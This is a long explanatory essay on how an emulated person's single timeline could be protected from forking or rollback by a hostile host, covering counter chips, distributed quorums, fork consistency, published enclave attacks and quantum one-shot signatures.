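Suppose Ana's step number and the chip's count are both 41, and the host has saved a copy of her sealed state. He wants to see how she reacts to a dinner invitation, then restore the copy and give her bad news instead.

1. He sends the invitation to the chip, which signs "invitation, 41" and raises its count to 42.
2. He gives the controller the signed invitation and Ana's sealed state. Both have the number 41, so the controller runs the step. Ana hears the invitation, and her new sealed state has the number 42.
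3. He loads the saved state, in which her step number is 41 again.
4. He sends the bad news to the chip, which signs "bad news, 42" because its count has moved on.
5. He gives the controller the signed news and the saved state. The controller finds 42 on the input and 41 in the state, and stops.

The host restored everything except the count inside the chip. He can't change the 42 on the input to 41 without invalidating the chip's signature, and he can't change the 41 in the state to 42 without invalidating the controller's. His only input for step 41 is the invitation. He can give Ana that again, but this is an exact re-run, which the core promise allows. He can also give the signed news to her newer state, but then she hears the news after the invitation. Copying the whole computer doesn't help, because he can't copy the chip.

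Since the chip signs only one input for each number, Ana's state at step 41 can lead to only one state at step 42, which can lead to only one at step 43, and so on for the rest of her life.

Silence must also count as an input, so the controller needs a signed entry for every moment at which a message could arrive, even if the entry is empty. If Ana could run without a signature whenever nobody called, the host could create two different continuations from one snapshot by having her phone ring now in one and a minute later in the other. With ten such moments a second, Ana would use up 864,000 numbers a day. The host could use fewer by having the chip sign one entry for a long silence, such as a night's sleep, as long as he committed to the silence in advance.

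### What the chip should sign

Ana's inputs may be too large for a small chip to sign easily. A tenth of a second of sharp video can take up a hundred kilobytes, and the chip would have to sign that much ten times a second. The host can instead send the chip a hash of the input, which is typically 32 bytes long whatever the input's size. The controller then hashes the input it receives and checks that the chip signed the same hash. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, so signing the hash commits the host to one input as firmly as signing the input itself. Sending only the hash also keeps the content of Ana's messages out of the chip.

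A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested also including a hash of the previous state in the signature. This would help if Ana carelessly approved one chip for two forks. Under the basic scheme, if both new women were waiting for number 7, the host could give them the same signed input and so run two people on one chip. If the signature also covers the sealed state that the input is meant for, only one of the women can use it, so she moves on to number 8 and the other can't continue.

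The chip could also keep a running summary of Ana's whole history:

h[t+1] = hash(h[t], input[t])

Each summary depends on every input so far, so if two branches of Ana ever receive different inputs, their summaries differ from then on, even if their later inputs are the same. Two of her friends can therefore check whether they have been talking to the same Ana by comparing Ana's 32-byte summaries.

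### Naming a second chip

To permit a fork, Ana names the public key of a second chip. The controller then produces two sealed states, one for Ana, tied to her old chip, and one for the new woman, tied to the second. Each chip's signatures work for only one of the two women. Naming a chip also sets most of the terms of the permission. It allows one copy, made from Ana's state at that step, and the copy can't run without that chip.

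Ana needs to be sure the key belongs to a real chip. Otherwise the host could generate a key pair on his laptop, tell her the public key came from a chip, and sign whatever he liked with the secret key. The new woman would then have no protection against being reset. Christiano suggests that the manufacturer sign the public key of every chip it makes, so that Ana can check the signature before she agrees.

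She can move to another host in much the same way. She gives an instruction to continue only under a chip in the new host's building, and the controller produces one new state, tied to that chip. Her old host still has her earlier states. His chip has already used up their numbers, so he can repeat her past, including the move, but can't continue her from those states in any other way.

### How long would a counter last?

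Engineers already build systems of this kind for ordinary programs. They call the goal state continuity, meaning that a protected program always resumes from its latest state. In 2011 Parno and colleagues built Memoir, which uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs. The chip's permanent memory holds a running summary of the program's inputs, like Ana's h, and each snapshot contains the summary as it stood at that point. When someone presents a snapshot and an input, Memoir compares the two summaries:

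- If they match, the snapshot is the latest. Memoir adds the new input to the chip's summary and then runs the program.
- If the chip's summary is ahead by exactly this input, the computer may have crashed before saving the result. Memoir runs the same input again.
- Otherwise Memoir refuses to run the program.

Parno and colleagues checked the safety of this design with a computer-verified proof of 5,816 steps. The proof covers the logic but not the chip. The TPM standard of the time required counters to support only one increment every five seconds, so Ana would live at a fiftieth of normal speed. Writing to the chip's permanent memory was faster, but that memory was expected to last only about 100,000 writes.

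*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured the counters that Intel provided for SGX, its enclave technology. Some of these counters could keep up with ten inputs a second, but not for long.

| Where the count is kept | Time per update | Updates before it wears out | Life at ten inputs a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPM permanent memory | 34–82 milliseconds | About 100,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
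| Intel SGX counter | 80–250 milliseconds | 1.05 million | 29 hours, if the model is fast enough |

*Speicher* (2019), a design for secure storage, likewise reports that SGX counters wear out within a couple of days. Ana would need about 32 billion updates to live for a hundred years, enough to wear out 30,000 SGX counters. Matetic and colleagues also found that removing the motherboard's battery or reinstalling Intel's software deleted every counter, so her host could destroy her count in a few minutes.

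A 64-bit count would last 58 billion years at this rate, but the memory that preserves it through a power cut wears out with repeated writes. A second version of Memoir keeps the latest summary in a part of the TPM that doesn't wear out but loses its contents when the power fails. This version writes to permanent memory only twice per restart, so that memory should last about 136 years at one restart a day.

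This version requires the computer to have a backup power supply. If the power fails without warning, the summary is lost and the program can't continue. Ana's host could therefore kill her by cutting the power, but he couldn't roll her back that way, and he can kill her under any of these schemes. Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request, or 59 in this version. That delay would take up more than half the time between Ana's inputs, but a modern chip built for the job could probably be much faster.

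### Letting other machines remember

Matetic and colleagues' own answer was to let a group of machines remember one another's counts, so that nobody had to write each update to slow permanent memory. An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, but hundreds of milliseconds when the machines were in different parts of the world. The group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines if an attacker may have broken f of them and another u may be unreachable. With one of each, n is four, and every update needs approval from three machines. Suppose each machine approves only one input for each of Ana's steps. To fork her, the host would need three approvals for the invitation and three for the bad news. Any two groups of three out of four machines have at least two members in common, and he has broken only one, so at least one honest machine would have to approve both inputs. It won't.

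By the same formula, if Ana used only three machines, they could withstand two break-ins if all three were always reachable, or one outage if nobody had broken into any of them, but not one break-in and one outage together.

An attacker who resets every machine at once can still send the whole group back to its starting point, so Ana should want the machines to have different owners.

A group can also keep enough data to bring her back. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *ROLLBACCINE*, distinguish rollback detection from rollback resistance. Detection stops a program from running on old data but may leave it with nothing newer to run on. Resistance also recovers the lost data so that the program can continue. Rollbaccine provides resistance by copying every disk write to backup machines. If somebody replaces the disk's contents with an old version, it restores the latest data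 from a backup. The program it protects doesn't need to be modified.

Rollbaccine slowed most of the test programs by at most 19 per cent. The exception was a simulated mail server that constantly forces data onto the disk, where throughput overhead was 71 per cent and each operation took 2.7 times as long. Ana's controller would also have to save data after every input, but it could save just the signed input. The same starting state and inputs always lead to the same later state, so a nightly snapshot and a log of the day's inputs would be enough to restore her.

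### If the host breaks the chip

Rollbaccine and Memoir assume the attacker can't break into the hardware. If Ana's host extracts her chip's secret key, he can sign any input for any step and reset her as often as he likes. He may still be unable to read her mind, because the controller uses a different key. But every snapshot he saved while she relied on that chip becomes usable again, even if she has since moved to another. She could limit the damage by changing chips every year and having each old chip erase its key, so no one could extract it later.

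The manufacturer could forge signatures without breaking the chip's security, either by keeping a copy of every chip's secret key or by certifying a public key that belongs to no chip. A government could order it to do either. Ana couldn't tell, because a signature made with a stolen or copied key is identical to a genuine one.

Recent attacks on enclaves are discouraging. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory with second-hand equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. Earlier work had put the price at about 170,000 dollars. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer could recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Chuang and colleagues attacked fully updated Intel machines and extracted the key used to certify that an enclave is genuine.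 With that key, Ana's host could convince her sister that Ana was running in an enclave when she was running on an ordinary computer.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went further and rolled back the memory itself. Their device sits between the processor and the memory and drops chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The encryption doesn't reveal this, because old data decrypts just as well as current data. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs under 200 dollars and that the attack gave full control of protected virtual machines on Intel's TDX, but had a more limited effect on AMD's equivalent. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine, and Ana's host has both.

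Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. The processor uses this secret to derive the key that signs its security reports. Another software attack let a malicious host read and alter the memory of protected machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD acknowledged that flaw and issued firmware updates.

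AMD and Intel exclude some physical attacks from the protection they promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on scope. In a separate notice about earlier attacks, Intel says its server memory encryption does not protect against replay by someone with physical access, though it recommends an optional mode that helps against some attacks. Both companies told the DDRop researchers that the DDRop attack was also out of scope.

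These exclusions make sense for a bank that mainly fears hackers and rents a server from a cloud company it trusts, but not for Ana, who wants protection from whoever owns the building. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in existing systems, where people use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator, but the enclaves' makers rely on the operator for physical security.

A small counter chip avoids part of the problem. Ana's counter needs only a few dozen bytes, which fit inside the chip, so the host has no external memory traffic to record or drop. Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs protected against replay but could hold only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up that protection to reach a terabyte. If Ana ran entirely in a server enclave, these attacks would apply to her directly. But small chips aren't safe either. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites TPM-Fail, an attack that undermined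 the TPM's security reports without physical access.

Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for better server hardware and proposes checking who has the machine. The organisation that looks after it signs the processor's unique identity number, and a remote user checks that signature along with the processor's own report. In his tests the extra check took about five milliseconds. This would expose a thief who falsely claimed to keep the machine in a well-guarded data centre, but it wouldn't restrain the organisation that signs. Ana could use the check to make sure that somebody other than her host had her counter chip. Her inputs would then have to travel to that person's building for a signature, which might be too slow if she ran much faster than human speed.

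### Chips from different makers

Ana could also require every input to carry signatures from three chips, each made by a different manufacturer and kept in a different building. The host would then have to break all three chips, or get help from all three manufacturers, to fork her.

The messaging service Signal protects its users' backups in a similar way. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues) describes SVR3, which lets someone who has lost her phone recover her key with a short PIN. SVR3 limits wrong guesses, so it has to prevent an attacker from rolling back the count. It divides the key between an Intel enclave at Microsoft, an AMD enclave at Google and an Amazon enclave at Amazon. An attacker who breaks two of the three still gets only the permitted number of guesses.

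SVR3 keeps the counts in the enclaves' working memory, where a host can't replace them by loading an old disk. Several machines at each company hold copies, so the counts survive if one machine loses power. Raft, the standard method for keeping such copies in agreement, fails if somebody physically rolls back one machine's memory, so Connell and colleagues modified it to tolerate up to two rolled-back machines in each group.

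SVR3 costs a quarter of a cent per user per year, and Signal had already given an early version to millions of people when Connell and colleagues described it. Recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds, which is fine for something people rarely do but would be too long for signing each of Ana's ten inputs a second. Recovery also requires all three companies' systems to be working. If Ana adopted the same rule, an outage at any one of them would pause her.

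Chips from different makers can share a weakness. DDRop works against server processors from both Intel and AMD because neither checks that data in memory is current. An attacker with access to both buildings might therefore defeat two of SVR3's three protections with the same device, leaving only Amazon's enclave, which is a good reason to have a third maker with a different design. SVR3's defence also assumes that an attacker can only roll back whole pages of memory, but dropping individual writes may allow finer changes.

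### Receipts and public records

Ana's history could also be tied to other people's. In *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement*, Maniatis and Baker (2002) designed a way for services that don't trust one another to check one another's histories. Every so often, each service sends the others a signed summary of its own history. Each recipient checks that the summary continues the sender's last one, stores it and returns a receipt. These records survive even if the original service closes or stops cooperating. In a network of several hundred services, this used about 2 to 8 per cent of a PC's processing power.

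For Ana, the summary would be h, and the witnesses might be her sister's computer, her bank and a library. Suppose she sends them the summary every hour and refuses to continue without their receipts. The witnesses accept only one version of her history, so only one branch can continue past four o'clock.

But the host chooses which branch to submit. Between three and four o'clock, he can run a thousand copies of Ana from the same snapshot, try a different argument on each, and submit the summary of the copy who gave in. She can't protect herself by refusing to sign anything important until the receipts arrive, because he would submit a branch in which she was ready to sign. Requiring a receipt before every input would take away his choice, but the witnesses would then be doing the same job as the counter chip.

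A public ledger, such as the blockchain proposed under Christiano's essay, has the same difficulty. Bitcoin, for example, adds a block about every ten minutes, so the host would have plenty of time for rehearsals between posts.

The ledger would give an emulated person things a chip can't. Its blocks are dated, so she could compare the dates with her own sense of time and work out how fast she was running. If it included news reports, she would see the same version of events as everyone else. Her authorised copies could leave encrypted messages for one another, and hosts who treated people well could build a public reputation.

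All of this depends on seeing the real ledger. The commenter who proposed the ledger thought proof of stake might make forgery harder. In such a system, people who hold the ledger's currency approve new blocks, so the host would need their keys instead of a lot of computing power. But the host might buy old keys from people who had sold their currency and no longer cared what happened to it.

### What Ana can check when she is cut off

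The host can withhold any message to Ana, but he can't forge signatures. If the evidence she requires doesn't arrive, the controller stops, and she doesn't experience the wait. If it does arrive, what she can conclude depends on its source.

| Evidence Ana receives | What she can conclude | How the host could still deceive her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chip's signature on her input and step number | The chip has approved no other input for this step | Extract the chip's key or get help from its maker |
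| Approval from three of four machines | No other input has three approvals for this step | Break two of the machines |
| Signatures from three makers' chips | At least one sound chip has approved only this input | Break all three chips |
| Receipts for the past hour | The witnesses have accepted no other version of her history | Rehearse during the hour and submit the branch he prefers |
| Her post on a blockchain like Bitcoin's, followed by new blocks | Somebody did the computing needed to add those blocks | Show her an old copy and do the computing himself |

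The table assumes that Ana had genuine public keys for the chips and witnesses before the host took control of her messages. If the host supplied the keys, he could impersonate all the chips and witnesses.

### When separated branches meet

Even without a trusted chip, Ana's friends might catch a host who has forked her. Suppose he gives one Ana the dinner invitation and lets her talk only to her sister, and gives the other Ana the bad news and lets her talk only to a colleague. Each Ana signs the latest value of h together with her step number and attaches both to her messages. The sister and the colleague each see a consistent history. But if they compare the values they received, they will find two different ones for step 42, both with Ana's signature. Anyone who can check the signatures can then see that somebody has forked her.

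Computer scientists call this property fork consistency. A dishonest server can show different histories to different people, but once it has separated two of them, it can't let either see the other's later actions without being detected. The host therefore has to keep the sister's circle and the colleague's circle permanently separate, because a single message from one version of Ana could expose him if it reached the other circle.

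*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) applies a strict form of this property to programs in enclaves and lets each user find out when a chosen number of other users, typically a majority, have acknowledged an action. Suppose Ana has five trusted friends and waits until three of them have acknowledged her latest summary. Another branch would also need three acknowledgements, so at least one friend would have to acknowledge both branches, and a careful friend would notice the conflict. The system works without hardware counters, and a test database using it ran at 72 to 98 per cent of its speed in an enclave without this protection.

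The friends' computers could also be rolled back and lose data they had acknowledged. Chockler and Gotsman study how to build reliable storage from machines with this weakness.

Fork consistency works best against a host who lets both branches talk to other people, such as one who wants to sell Ana's labour to two customers. It does little against a host who resets her in private. If he wakes her, questions her for ten minutes and deletes her before she has contacted anyone, her friends receive only one history and have no inconsistency to detect. To prevent this, the controller has to require a signature before Ana hears the first question.

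## Can simpler devices or quantum states replace the trusted chip?

A counter chip has to hold a secret key, compute signatures and keep its count through every power cut, and a flaw in any of these could let the host fork Ana. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano describes a much simpler device that could do the same job. It stores two secrets, and when its owner asks for either one, the other is lost for good. Christiano thinks this would be somewhat easier to build than general trusted hardware. He also sketches a quantum scheme in which Ana would not have to trust any device.

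### A hundred devices for every moment

A manufacturer numbers the devices and publishes one public key. The two secrets in device 12 are the manufacturer's signatures on "12, 0" and "12, 1", so only the manufacturer can make them, but anyone can check them with the public key. Ana's sealed state lists the devices that the host must use up to continue her. Christiano wants a hundred devices for each step, but four are enough to show how the scheme works.

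Suppose Ana's state lists devices 11 to 14, and the host wants to deliver the dinner invitation.

1. He gives the controller the invitation and the numbers of four new devices, 15 to 18, for the step after this one.
2. The controller hashes the invitation and the new numbers together to get a string of four bits, say 0110. It gives him the string and waits.
3. He asks device 11 for secret 0, device 12 for secret 1, device 13 for secret 1 and device 14 for secret 0.
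4. The controller checks the four signatures, runs the step and lists devices 15 to 18 in Ana's new state.

The host then reloads the old state and tries the bad news, which hashes to 0011.

| Device | Secret he used for the invitation | Secret he needs for the bad news | Can he supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | Yes, he has it already |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | Yes, he has it already |
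| 14 | 0 | 1 | No |

He can't continue. He would also fail if he sent the same invitation with different devices for the next step, because the string depends on their numbers too. If it didn't, he could give two copies of Ana separate sets of devices and fork her one step later.

He can still do an exact re-run by recording the four secrets and reusing them with the same invitation. If he loses that record before saving Ana's new state, the devices can't produce the secrets again, and nobody can ever continue her.

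Four bits allow only sixteen strings, so rewording the bad news until it also gave 0110 would take him about sixteen tries. With 100 devices, matching one particular string would take about 2^100 tries, which is infeasible. But he needs far fewer tries if the hash function is public and he chooses both messages. Christiano mentions the danger of such a match but doesn't estimate how hard it would be to find. A rough calculation suggests that 100 devices are too few.

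The host writes 2^50 versions of the invitation and 2^50 versions of the bad news, changing only details such as spacing between versions of the same message. This gives him 2^100 pairs, each with one chance in 2^100 of producing the same string, so he can expect about one match. A computer that hashed a billion messages a second would finish both lists in 26 days. He would gain only two branches from one state, which is far too few for a reset attack that takes thousands of conversations but enough to extract Ana's secret number from the Schnorr scheme. With 256 devices he would need about 2^128 versions of each message, which is the margin cryptographers usually want.

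The scheme also uses up many devices. By a similar rough estimate, ten inputs a second would use 86.4 million devices a day at 100 devices per input, or 221 million at 256 per input. Even at a hundredth of a cent each, 86.4 million devices would cost 8,640 dollars a day. The host could use fewer devices by committing to a long input all at once. This would work for a film but not for a conversation, because what Ana's sister says next depends on what Ana has just said.

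A host who extracted both secrets from all the devices on Ana's list could continue that state on as many inputs as he liked. He could then name the same broken devices for every later step. The controller should therefore require device numbers to always go up, so that he has to break a new set each time. As with the counter chip, the manufacturer could fork Ana without breaking any devices.

### Programs that run once

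Cryptographers call Christiano's device a one-time memory. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used it to build programs that a user can run on only one input of their choice. The user learns the result for that input and nothing else about the program.

The sender scrambles the program so that it runs only on coded inputs. For each bit of the input, a one-time memory holds two random codes, one for 0 and one for 1. The user takes one code from each memory and loses the other, so he can run the scrambled program on only one input. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this works for any ordinary program once the length of the input is fixed.

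In principle, somebody could turn each step of Ana's life into a one-time program, but they would have to prepare in advance a freshly scrambled copy of her whole brain for every step. Christiano's scheme needs far fewer resources because its memory devices hold only signatures and the same controller works for every step.

Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, point out that a one-time memory does no computing, which makes it easier to inspect for flaws. A factory could also mass-produce the devices without knowing what anyone would use them for. But according to a blog post, *One-Time Programs* (2022), the hardware that one-time programs need doesn't exist. The post describes an attempt to build the programs from hardware that phones and cloud services already contain. For Ana, using that hardware would bring back the complicated chips that the simple device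 was meant to replace.

### Why an uncopyable state is not enough

The host can copy everything on his disks, but not an unknown quantum state. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in state |0⟩, state |1⟩, or a superposition of the two, such as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Measuring this superposition gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and leaves the qubit in the corresponding state, so the superposition is lost.

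The proof that nobody can copy such states takes only a few lines. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum machines are linear, which means that what they do to a sum is the sum of what they do to its parts. Given (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the machine would therefore produce

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Two real copies would instead be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 × (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 = (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2

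These are different states. If you measured two real copies, the results would disagree half the time, but the two qubits from the machine would always agree. So no machine can copy every qubit.

Broadbent and colleagues proved that storing a program in a quantum state doesn't make it a one-time program, even if nobody can copy the state and users have limited computing power. Suppose somebody stores a one-time memory's two secrets in a quantum state, together with a procedure for getting either one out. The host asks for secret 0. If the procedure is reliable, the answer is certain before he reads it, so reading it doesn't disturb the state. He can then run the procedure backwards, which restores the original state without copying it, and ask for secret 1.

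The only exceptions are trivial. For example, if a program adds its user's number to a secret number, the user can work out the secret from one answer, so running the program again reveals nothing more.

The attack relies on a predictable answer, so *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) studies programs whose answers are partly random. If a program can give any of a trillion valid answers to the same input, reading one destroys the superposition of the others, and the user can no longer run the program backwards. Digital signatures can have this property, since a message may have many valid signatures.

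### Christiano's quantum secret

Christiano's sketch replaces the devices with a small quantum computer that the host owns and Ana doesn't trust. The computer holds a quantum secret that the host can't copy. Before each of Ana's steps, the controller makes the computer change the secret irreversibly and prove that it did.

The sketch adapts work by Urmila Mahadev on checking what an untrusted quantum computer has done. It uses functions that give the same output for two different inputs, where only someone with secret information can find both inputs. Suppose such a function gives the same output for 010 and 101. The controller knows both strings, and the quantum computer holds a superposition of them:

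(|010⟩ + |101⟩)/√2

If the host measures this superposition directly, he gets one string and loses the other. He can instead apply an operation called a Hadamard transform before measuring, which makes the two parts of the superposition interfere. Because 010 and 101 differ in all three places, he then always gets a string with an even number of 1s, such as 011. If they differed in only two places, only the number of 1s in those two places would have to be even. A host who had already measured the state and kept 010 would get an odd number of 1s half the time, so the controller can test whether he still had the superposition. With a hundred functions, a cheat would pass every test about once in 2^100 attempts.

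To move Ana forward, the controller would send the quantum computer encrypted instructions for turning her hundred secrets into new ones. It would then request measurements to confirm that the old secrets were gone. Christiano leaves the design of this step to an expert. For a fork, the quantum computer would expand the hundred secrets to four hundred. The controller would use up two hundred in tests and give each of the two women a hundred. With Ana's permission, the host could therefore fork her without finding another trusted chip.

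Christiano guesses that the idea has "at least 85% odds" of working, but he hasn't fully specified the protocol. He calls it vague and says it needs new ideas and analysis.

He also explains that it would fail against a host with a quantum computer big enough to run Ana and her home in superposition too. If Ana's controller runs on an ordinary computer, every answer from the quantum computer has to reach it as ordinary bits. A host who continued one state on two inputs would then have answers to two different challenges on the same secret, which the functions are meant to prevent. But if Ana and her home were also in superposition, the irreversible measurement would be just another step inside the host's machine. The host could ask Ana whether she will sign, read her answer, and run everything backwards until the secret was intact again. For a given input her answer is certain, so reading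 it would disturb almost nothing. The same attack rules out quantum one-time programs.

Christiano expects quantum computers with quadrillions of qubits to exist eventually. Until then, Ana should at least have the old secrets destroyed regularly, so that nobody can revive her earlier snapshots. The scheme also doesn't cover snapshots that the host took before the quantum secret was in place.

### A key that can sign only once

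In 2020 Ryan Amos, Marios Georgiou, Aggelos Kiayias and Mark Zhandry proposed the one-shot signature, which fits Ana's problem better. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) explains that anyone can generate an ordinary public key together with a quantum signing key that can sign any message, but only one. The signature is ordinary data that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. Even the person who made the key can't produce valid signatures on two different messages.

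The scheme uses a hash function that sends many strings to the same output. The signer puts a quantum computer into a superposition of all possible strings, computes their hashes and measures only the hash. The measured hash is the public key. The quantum computer now holds a superposition of the strings with that hash, and this superposition is the signing key.

Suppose those strings are 0011, 0110, 1000 and 1101. A signature on the message "0" is any of them that begins with 0, and a signature on "1" is any that begins with 1. To sign "0", the signer measures the first qubit. If she gets 0, she measures the rest and has, say, 0110. If she gets 1, she first applies an operation that moves the state over to the strings beginning with 0. Either way she ends up with one string and has lost the others. To sign "1" as well, she would have to find a second string with the same hash, which a good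 hash function makes infeasible. (Real strings are far longer, and other versions sign long messages.)

It was hard to find a hash function that allowed this and to prove it secure. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) recounts that another researcher found a fatal bug in the 2020 proof, which Amos and his co-authors then retracted. The bug didn't lead to an attack, but it left open whether one-shot signatures were possible. The 2025 paper gives a new construction and proves it secure, assuming that learning with errors is hard and that indistinguishability obfuscation exists in an especially strong form.

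One-shot signatures would add risk even though Ana's controller already depends on obfuscation. Anyone who runs a one-shot signature scheme has a quantum computer, which could break the older kind of obfuscation that uses elliptic curves, so Ana could no longer rely on that kind. Shmueli and Zhandry leave open whether one-shot signatures are possible without obfuscation.

### One timeline from a chain of keys

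One-shot signatures could replace the counter chip if each signature covers both Ana's next input and the public key for the step after it. Suppose Ana's sealed state contains public key 1. The host generates key 2 and uses key 1 to sign the invitation together with public key 2. The controller checks the signature, runs the step and puts public key 2 into Ana's new state. Her evening then looks like this:

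Key 1 signs: invitation, public key 2

Key 2 signs: dinner, public key 3

If the host rolls Ana back and tries to give her the bad news, he needs a second signature from key 1, which no longer exists. It doesn't matter that he generated all the keys himself. The signature has to cover the next key as well as the input. Otherwise he could give two copies of Ana the same invitation with different next keys, then fork her one step later.

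Shmueli and Zhandry describe the same kind of chain for quantum money, where spending one coin twice corresponds to forking Ana. To pay Bob, Alice signs the public key he has just generated, which uses up her own key and leaves him with the coin.

To permit a fork, Ana would need a signature on two next keys:

Key 3 signs: fork, public key 4, public key 5

The controller would then produce one woman tied to key 4 and another tied to key 5, and neither could continue with the other's key. The signature shows only that the host has used up key 3. Only Ana can permit a fork, so the controller should accept two next keys only at a step where she has asked for one.

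Cryptographers already use branching chains for other purposes. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree in which each key signs two new keys. *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money* (2026) includes a construction that signs three at a time.

Ana can change hosts by the same method as in the money example. The new host generates a key, and the old host uses up his own key to sign the new one. Before Ana agrees to move, the new host should check that his quantum key works, because a faulty one would leave her stuck. *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (2026) describes a test that checks a key without using it up, by running the signing procedure in superposition and not measuring the signature.

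*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) comes very close to a single-timeline guarantee. Its method protects programs that keep a changing internal state, and is aimed at "preventing adversarial forking or rollback". The user can generate as many quantum tokens as he likes, but each has a serial number, and he can't use the same number to run the program on two inputs. To hand the program over, the old user uses up his token to approve the new user's serial number. They need to exchange only ordinary messages.

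Liu and colleagues give the example of a company that sells limited access to its software, and they don't discuss emulated people. Christiano's essay doesn't mention one-shot signatures. The link between the two is an inference from how the schemes work, and nobody has proved that this chain would protect Ana. The proof by Liu and colleagues also assumes an idealised black box that everyone can consult but nobody can open. They suggest that obfuscation could replace the box, but don't prove that this would be safe.

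With the chain, Ana still has to trust whoever generates the obfuscated programs that all the keys depend on, because that person could forge signatures if they kept a copy of the secret hidden inside the programs. But they generate the programs only once, whereas with chips Ana has to trust the maker of every new one.

A host who could run Ana in superposition would defeat the chain as well. He would produce the signature without measuring it, let the controller check it inside his quantum computer, read Ana's reply and run everything backwards. He could then use key 1 to sign the bad news. Like Christiano's sketch, the chain protects her only while no host can obtain such a machine.

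### What it would take to build

Muraleedharan and colleagues at the companies BTQ Technologies and QPerfect have estimated how large a quantum computer this would require. They count logical qubits, each of which would take many less reliable physical qubits to build. The table gives three of their settings, for keys that sign a single bit.

| Security setting | Length of public key | Logical qubits | Operations to generate a key | Operations to sign, when the first measurement gives the wrong bit |
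| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 bits | 206 | 226,000 | 311,000 |
| 5 | 40 bits | 479 | 8.1 million | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 180 bits | 2,438 | 678 million | 761 million |

The smallest setting would be useless to Ana because a forger could find a second signature for a four-bit public key in about sixteen tries on an ordinary computer. At the largest setting, the best quantum search that Muraleedharan and colleagues consider would take about 2^90 steps. Even at that setting, one of the sizes is an eighth of what Shmueli and Zhandry's proof requires, though Muraleedharan and colleagues think it is enough to stop the most likely attacks.

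Ana's host would need to sign more than one bit, so he could hash the input and the next public key down to 256 bits and sign the hash. By their formula, this takes 2,950 logical qubits at the largest setting. The first measurement would almost never give the right 256 bits, so nearly every signature would need the correction. Generating one key and signing with another would then take about 1.4 billion operations. A quantum computer that did a million operations a second, one after another, would need 24 minutes for each of Ana's steps. Doing many operations at once would shorten this, but Ana needs ten steps a second.

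All of these counts leave out the obfuscation. The circuit is also a simplified version of Shmueli and Zhandry's scheme, and Muraleedharan and colleagues note that the simplification creates a vulnerability. An attacker can run key generation twice on entangled qubits, whose measurements always agree, to get two copies of one signing key and sign two messages. They suggest altering the circuit to prevent this, but leave the alteration and its proof for later work. The altered scheme would also require obfuscating a quantum circuit, which is even less developed than obfuscating an ordinary circuit.

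Experiments have dealt with much smaller tasks. *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs* (2017) encoded simple one-time programs in single photons. It avoided the impossibility proof by allowing the programs to sometimes give wrong answers. Such errors would be a problem for Ana, because a signature with one wrong bit is invalid, and an honest host could not then continue her.

The host also has to store a quantum key between steps. At the largest setting, a key that signs 256 bits takes up 466 logical qubits. The key needs to last only a tenth of a second if Ana receives ten inputs a second, but if she pauses herself for a year, it has to last a year or the host has to keep replacing it. He could replace it without waking her by using each key, just before it decays, to sign the next one. The controller would check the whole series of signatures when she resumed.

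But if the cooling fails and the key is lost, nobody can sign Ana's next input, and she can never continue. A spare key would prevent this, but would also let the host fork her. Ana could agree in advance that her sister may appoint a new key after an accident, but she would have to trust her sister not to appoint two.

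## What could still go wrong under a working guarantee?

A single-timeline guarantee stops anyone from returning to an old version of Ana, so the better it works, the less useful her backups are if her latest version is lost. The host can also still harm her in several ways without forking her.

### Backups that nobody can run

Suppose a fire destroys the host's computers on Thursday night. Ana's counter chip was in another building, and her sister has a backup of Ana's sealed state from Sunday night. That state has already received Monday's first input, so the controller won't run it with any other input.

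A commenter under Christiano's essay worked out that the sister can run the backup on exactly the inputs that Ana received from Monday to Thursday, in the same order and with the original signatures. If she has all of them, Ana reaches the state lost in the fire and carries on with nothing missing. If the inputs from Tuesday afternoon are gone, nobody can run Ana past Tuesday lunchtime.

Keeping every input takes a lot of storage but is possible. Sharp video at one megabyte per second comes to 86 gigabytes a day. An evening alone in her virtual home would add almost nothing, because the home is part of her state. The sister can also delete any inputs older than the latest backup.

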